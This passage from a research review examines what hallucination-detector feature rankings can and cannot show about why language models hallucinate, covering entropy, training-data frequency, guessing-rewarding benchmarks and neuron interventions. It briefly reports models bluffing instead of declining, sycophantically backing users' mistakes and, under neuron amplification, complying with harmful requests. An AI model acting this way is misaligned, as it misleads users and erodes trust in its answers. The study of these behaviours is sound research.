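The most consistent finding is that features of the same kind can replace one another. In the 2024 classifier, one feature often does as well as all four, and in *BEACON* four do almost as well as 31. In the HALT ablation, overall entropy added very little once the detector had alternatives entropy. A ranking within a group of related features is therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

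Some form of uncertainty also ranks high in every study that measures it, but in some studies it appears in the token probabilities and in others in disagreement between answers. This difference is partly due to the choice of features. The 2024 classifier used no repeated answers, so disagreement could not appear in its ranking. In *BEACON*, many overlapping measures of disagreement share the top places, and their total importance depends on how many of them the researchers included.

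The task matters at least as much. A single wrong date affects a few token probabilities but hardly changes the answer's embedding, which favours token confidence. Differences in task may explain why names and numbers look important in some studies but not in others. In the finance questions, the errors occur in names and numbers, and Lu and colleagues rank nouns and numerals highest for some models. In *BEACON*, which mixes seven kinds of question, uncertainty at named entities ranks 15th. It probably also shares its gain with maximum token entropy, since the most uncertain token is often part of a name.

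The direction of a feature's association with hallucination is no more stable than its rank. It reverses for average probability between scoring models in the 2024 regressions, for the LayerNorm feature between two sizes of Llama 2, and for the TopK score on reading comprehension between GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4. Rankings by gain or by average absolute SHAP value discard the direction, so a reader could conclude that two models share a warning sign when a high value suggests hallucination in one and a correct answer in the other. A ranking is safer to reuse if it comes with each feature's own AUROC for every model and dataset separately, including any values below 0.5.

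## What a ranking can show about why models hallucinate

If token entropy ranks first among a hallucination detector's inputs, a reader might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs its own test: that the detector relies on entropy, that entropy predicts hallucination, or that whatever raises entropy also makes models hallucinate.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The detector relies on entropy | Change the entropy values given to the detector and see whether its scores change |
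| Entropy predicts hallucination | Measure entropy's AUROC on new answers with accurate labels |
| Missing knowledge, which raises entropy, causes hallucination | Add or remove the knowledge, keep everything else the same, and count the hallucinations |

Permutation importance and SHAP values measure how much a detector relies on a feature, and a feature's own AUROC measures how well that feature alone predicts hallucinations. No importance measure tests what causes hallucinations, because all of them use answers that the language model has already written. Shuffling a feature, for example, changes the detector's input but not those answers.

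A signal can predict which outputs are hallucinated without explaining why models hallucinate. On HaluEval, average token probability predicted which summaries were hallucinated, but probably because it identified who wrote them. An overfitted detector may also rely on a feature that predicts nothing on new data.

Some detection methods are called causal although they measure only what the detector relies on. *CausalGaze* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on earlier ones, as links in a network. It multiplies each weight by the gradient of the detector's loss and uses the result to strengthen or weaken the links. On TruthfulQA, the method reached an AUROC of 0.868 for Qwen2 7B, compared with 0.839 for an earlier network-based detector. The paper describes the method as a causal intervention that reveals the origins of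 hallucinations. However, the method alters only a copy of the links passed to the detector, so the language model's answer stays the same.

### From causes to entropy

Simhi and colleagues list several sources of low certainty that earlier research identified, including gaps in knowledge and ambiguity in the question or the training data. These sources affect errors differently:

- Missing knowledge: A model that never learned a person's birthday spreads its probability over many dates, and the one it picks is probably wrong. Entropy and errors both rise.
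- Ambiguity: A question with several right answers raises entropy without causing an error.
- Misconception: A model that saw a false claim many times in training repeats it with low entropy.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It knows the answers to 60 and gets them right with low entropy. It doesn't know the answers to another 20, so its entropy is high and 15 of its answers are wrong. Another 10 are ambiguous, and it answers them correctly with high entropy. It repeats a misconception on the last 10, with low entropy. The table shows what happens if a researcher fixes one of these problems, so that the model answers that group correctly and with low entropy.

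| Change | Errors | Questions with high entropy | AUROC of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 30 | 0.70 |
| Supply the missing facts | 10 | 10 | 0.44 |
| Clarify the ambiguous questions | 25 | 20 | 0.77 |
| Correct the misconceptions | 15 | 30 | 0.91 |

Clarifying the ambiguous questions removes a third of the high-entropy cases but prevents no errors. Correcting the misconceptions prevents 10 errors without changing entropy. Supplying the missing facts prevents the most errors, but high entropy then predicts correct answers, because only the ambiguous questions still have high entropy and the model answers those correctly. The same feature could therefore correlate with errors in opposite directions in two models that differ only in what they have learned. This may explain some of the reversals in published rankings.

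In this example, the label "hallucinated" covers both missing knowledge and misconceptions. In real datasets, it may also cover unsupported details in summaries, reasoning mistakes, and errors on questions the model can answer when they are worded differently. A feature's rank then depends on how common each cause is in the data. Researchers could partly avoid this dependence by grouping hallucinations by likely cause and ranking the features within each group.

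### Changing entropy without changing its source

Lowering the temperature also reduces the entropy of the distribution a model samples from, but it adds no knowledge. In the earlier example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raised the probability of 1889 from 70% to 84%. Since 1889 is the right year, the error rate fell from 30% to 16%.

If the model instead gives a wrong year 70% probability and the right one 30%, the same change in temperature lowers entropy by the same amount but raises the error rate from 70% to 84%. Across one question of each kind, the average error rate stays at 50%. Under greedy decoding, temperature has no effect on either answer.

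Entropy can contribute directly to an error when sampling picks a less likely token. But reducing entropy helps only when the right answer is already the most likely one.

The causal evidence for answer length is better than for most output-level features. Zhao and colleagues varied the length of the biographies they requested in an experiment, and found that a smaller share of claims had support in the longer ones. A high rank for length in a detector could not have provided this evidence.

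### The best case for a causal reading

A ranking can still help explain hallucination if it holds up under enough checks. Suppose entropy at the first word of an answer ranks first for a dozen models and within each of several datasets. Suppose also that people labelled the answers, and that each comparison used answers of equal length from a single model. Length, labelling programs, writing style and differences between datasets would then be unlikely to explain the result. The error could not have caused the entropy either, because the model computes the probabilities before it picks the word.

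The remaining explanations would be properties of the question or the model that affect both entropy and errors. Missing knowledge is one such property, but difficult reasoning or unusual wording could also affect both. The ranking would give researchers a short list of hypotheses to test by experiment.

A ranking can also count against an explanation. If a feature predicts hallucination in the full data but not among answers of equal length, its success in the full data probably came from length. A low rank is weaker evidence against an explanation, because opposite effects can cancel out. With 60 misconceptions instead of 10 in the example above, entropy would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, although missing knowledge would still cause 15 errors.

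No published ranking comes close to this best case. One recent ranking comes from *PHRBENCH* (2026), which tests what models do when a prompt contains a false statement. The researchers trained boosted trees on 24 features of the prompt to predict whether a model would correct the statement and then answer the question correctly. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.847 on new questions, and total prompt length had the largest share of the SHAP values, at 20.75%. The researchers write in the appendix that these values "should not be interpreted as causal effects".

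The warning is justified. Total length is the sum of three other features, the lengths of the question, the false statement and the candidate answers. These four features account for about 42% of the SHAP total, but because they overlap, the split among them is partly arbitrary. Length may also indicate the type of task, since only multiple-choice prompts list candidate answers. There is little reason to expect that padding a prompt would help a model notice a false statement. The main text is worded less carefully than the appendix and introduces the features as factors that may "trigger" a successful correction.

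### Training-data frequency

Research on why models hallucinate often starts with the training data. According to *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models answer less accurately when a question involves people, places or things that rarely appear in the training data.

The study tested whether simple word counts show the same effect. It used the RedPajama models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training data are public. The researchers counted how often sequences of one to five tokens from each question, and sequences of one or two tokens from the answers, appeared in that data.

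Questions with more frequent wording produced fewer hallucinations on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, but this frequency predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On CoQA, where the model takes its answers from a supplied passage, the two had no measurable relationship. The average log-probability of the answer was a better predictor than any frequency count. Very frequent answers were often hallucinated, which the researchers attribute to memorised or stock phrases.

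The counts added some information to log-probabilities. On balanced data from TriviaQA, they raised the accuracy of a small decision tree from 0.773 to 0.781. On NQ-Open they raised it from 0.588 to 0.727, but accuracy there varied widely between runs, and a simple threshold on log-probability reached 0.642.

This evidence is observational, so something other than rarity may cause the errors. For example, questions about obscure topics may be harder. The counts are also a crude measure of knowledge, because a phrase can appear thousands of times in text that omits the fact in question or states it wrongly.

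One of the stronger results, on CoQA, may come partly from answer length. Answers that appeared often in the training data were much more likely to be counted as correct when that required an exact match with the reference. A long answer is less likely to appear word for word in any text, and less likely to match the reference exactly even if it is true.

### Why rare facts produce errors

Kalai and Vempala (2024) explain mathematically why rare facts should lead to hallucinations even if the training data contain no mistakes. Suppose the data include 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would give birthdays not yet in the data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls this 20% the monofact rate.

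A well-calibrated model should therefore assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Nearly all of that 20% must then go to false statements, so the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. Country capitals appear many times in training data, so by the same argument the model should make few errors on them.

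Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to other kinds of error by comparing writing with judging. Take a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Let V be the number of possible valid statements and E the number of possible errors. The model's probabilities can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/E. The result is

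error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test set misclassified) − V/E − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted statements. It is small for a calibrated model.

The proof uses the classifier's two kinds of mistake, accepting errors and rejecting valid statements. Every error it accepts has a probability above 1/E, so if it accepts many errors, their total probability is large. If it rejects valid statements that make up a large share of real text, a calibrated model must give a similar share of its probability to rejected statements. The valid statements among them can have a total probability of at most V/E, so the rest of that share goes to errors.

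Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of the test set and δ is 0.02. If each person has one correct date, 364 wrong ones and one valid "I don't know", V/E is 2/364, or about 0.005. The model's error rate is then at least 17%.

This theory also explains why entropy should predict some hallucinations. A calibrated model that has no information about a birthday spreads its probability over 365 dates, so its entropy over dates is about 5.9 nats. The missing knowledge causes both the high entropy and the error. The theory assumes error-free data, so it gives no reason to expect high entropy for misconceptions.

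The bound applies to models that have not yet been trained to follow instructions and decline questions. In the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that a fully trained model should not hallucinate and so should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues also suggest why hallucinations persist after later training. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns none. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average. Guessing then scores better on average than declining only when p is above L/(1 + L), which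 is 75% for a penalty of 3 points.

One experiment tested how scoring affects the apparent value of a method that reduces hallucinations. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. Under the method, each model wrote two answers and declined to answer if it judged them inconsistent. Every model then gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

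The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each prompt, with penalties equivalent to 0, 1, 3 or 9 points. Kalai and colleagues report that the method now beat the ordinary answers for all four models at every penalty. With no penalty, however, it chose the better of the two answers instead of declining, so that result is for a different method. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but still not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, their ordinary answers scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

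The experiment shows that accuracy scores can favour a model that hallucinates more. It doesn't show that such scores made the models hallucinate, because nobody trained the same model under two scoring rules. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

Large differences between models suggest that missing knowledge is only part of the explanation. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe, with a prompt that allowed "NA" for unknown ones. No model could know anything about these species, yet the share of hallucinated answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. The hallucination rate evidently depends heavily on whether a model answers or declines, but the comparison can't show what produced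 the difference, because the models vary in size, data and training.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two further explanations. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, though this gives little indication of how often it happens on ordinary questions. The other is that training on human ratings rewards agreement, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained this way could support a user's mistake with high confidence, which entropy would not detect.

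### Experiments on training data and context

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory about rare facts in controlled simulations by varying the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. As this share increased, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about zero. Because they set the share themselves, the result is much stronger evidence of a cause than counts from an existing dataset.

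They also gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, but it made the models less well calibrated. The theory allows for this, since its lower limit on errors falls as miscalibration (δ) rises. The effect may be much larger or smaller in a commercial model.

Researchers can change the context more easily than the training data. Zhou and colleagues replaced correct passages in the context with false ones, which made models give wrong answers with high confidence. *PHRBENCH* tested 18 models in a similar way on 460 science and programming questions. Each question appeared once with a true statement added and several times with a false one.

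False statements lowered accuracy for all 18 models, by 7.7 percentage points on average and by 16.9 for GPT-5.2. The average token entropy of the responses fell for 13 models, which made their responses look more certain, and rose for the other five. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy dropped from 44.5% to 38.0% and entropy from 0.319 to 0.151. The paper mentions a reference scoring model, so some of the entropies may not come from the model that wrote the response.

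In this experiment, the researchers chose which statement to add and kept the question the same, so they can attribute the drop in accuracy to the false statements. They did not vary prompt length in this way, so the SHAP ranking in the same paper does not show whether prompt length causes hallucinations.

### Experiments on a model's internals

Researchers can also alter a model's activations and observe how its answers change. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons, the small units inside a model's layers, that are linked to hallucination. For each of six models, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that it answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. They measured how much each neuron contributed to the answer tokens and used the lasso to select a small set that predicted which answers were wrong.

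The selected neurons made up less than 0.1% of the total in every model. Classifiers based on them correctly classified 70–84% of new trivia answers, compared with 56–68% for classifiers based on the same number of random neurons. The classifiers based on the selected neurons also worked on most other question sets, but accuracy was only 43% for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented things.

These results concern prediction, so Gao and colleagues tested whether the neurons affect behavior by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3 while the models were answering. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give up correct answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. The trend was not steady for every model and task. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons control a general tendency to comply,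 and that hallucination is one result of this tendency.

That is causal evidence about compliance. The researchers had found the neurons using wrong answers to ordinary factual questions, but none of the four tests measured those. The closest was the test of whether the model accepts a false premise.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on two models with 4 billion parameters and did measure ordinary accuracy. In Gemma 3 4B, nine of the 348,160 neurons predicted hallucinations on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.811. Switching them off lowered the model's accuracy from 0.496 to 0.472, when it should have raised it if the neurons caused the errors. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered accuracy to 0.482, so more than half of the drop could be general damage from removing neurons.

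Cavus and colleagues interpret the extra drop as support for a causal role. The neurons seem to affect answers, but the result doesn't show that they produce hallucinations. The scoring may also hide a benefit, because it counts refusals as incorrect. If the model declined some questions instead of guessing, it would hallucinate less, but its accuracy would stay the same or fall. Counting wrong answers and refusals separately would show whether this happened.

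Selecting neurons also has the same weakness as ranking correlated features. In three tests on Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the lasso left out. When Cavus and colleagues penalised squared weights instead, at most a quarter of the selected neurons remained among the leading ones. No neuron was selected for all three groups of questions. A small set of neurons can therefore predict hallucinations without being the one place in the model where they arise.

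Other internal experiments start from the model's knowledge. In the *HACK* study, steering corrected more errors on facts that the model had learned. Ferrando and colleagues (2025), cited by Cavus and colleagues, found activation patterns that correspond to knowledge of a particular person or thing and showed that these patterns affect a chat model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues cite related case studies by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. If a model wrongly treats an unfamiliar name as familiar, it might answer when it should decline. Testing this would require changing the pattern for unfamiliar names and counting the invented answers.

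### Testing a highly ranked feature

An experiment with invented facts could test whether high entropy reflects missing knowledge. Wang, Dong and colleagues have already trained small models on invented biographies to study misleading surnames. Researchers could use the same approach to give each invented person an employer and randomly assign that fact to one of four conditions. If the causal paths described above are right, the results should look like this:

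| What the training data contain | Entropy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| The true employer, stated 100 times | Low | Few |
| The true employer, stated once | High | Many |
| Two true employers, each stated 50 times | High | Few |
| A false employer, stated 100 times | Low | Many |

The models should answer by greedy decoding and choose from a fixed list of employers with names of equal length. This rules out random sampling, answer length and most labelling errors as explanations for a difference between conditions. Each condition needs about 290 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 30%. The researchers should also train several copies of the model with different random assignments, because facts learned by one copy are not fully independent.

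They would then randomly split the facts stated only once into two halves. For the first half, they would continue training the model with 99 more statements of each person's true employer. For the second, they would add the same amount of text about unrelated people. If entropy is linked to errors because missing knowledge raises both, both should fall much more in the first half. If entropy falls but errors do not, something else must explain why entropy ranks high.

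Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy calculated from the model's scores, but the greedy answers and the error rate stay the same. A detector with a fixed threshold would flag fewer answers after either the extra training or a drop in temperature, although only the extra training could have made the answers more accurate.

Developers who can't retrain a model can test the same idea through the prompt. They can take real questions on which entropy is high, then add a short passage containing the answer to the prompts for a random half and an irrelevant passage of the same length to the rest. If errors fall more with the relevant passage, then supplying the information prevents those hallucinations. The same test is also worth running on low-entropy questions, where the passage may also correct misconceptions that the entropy ranking could not reveal.
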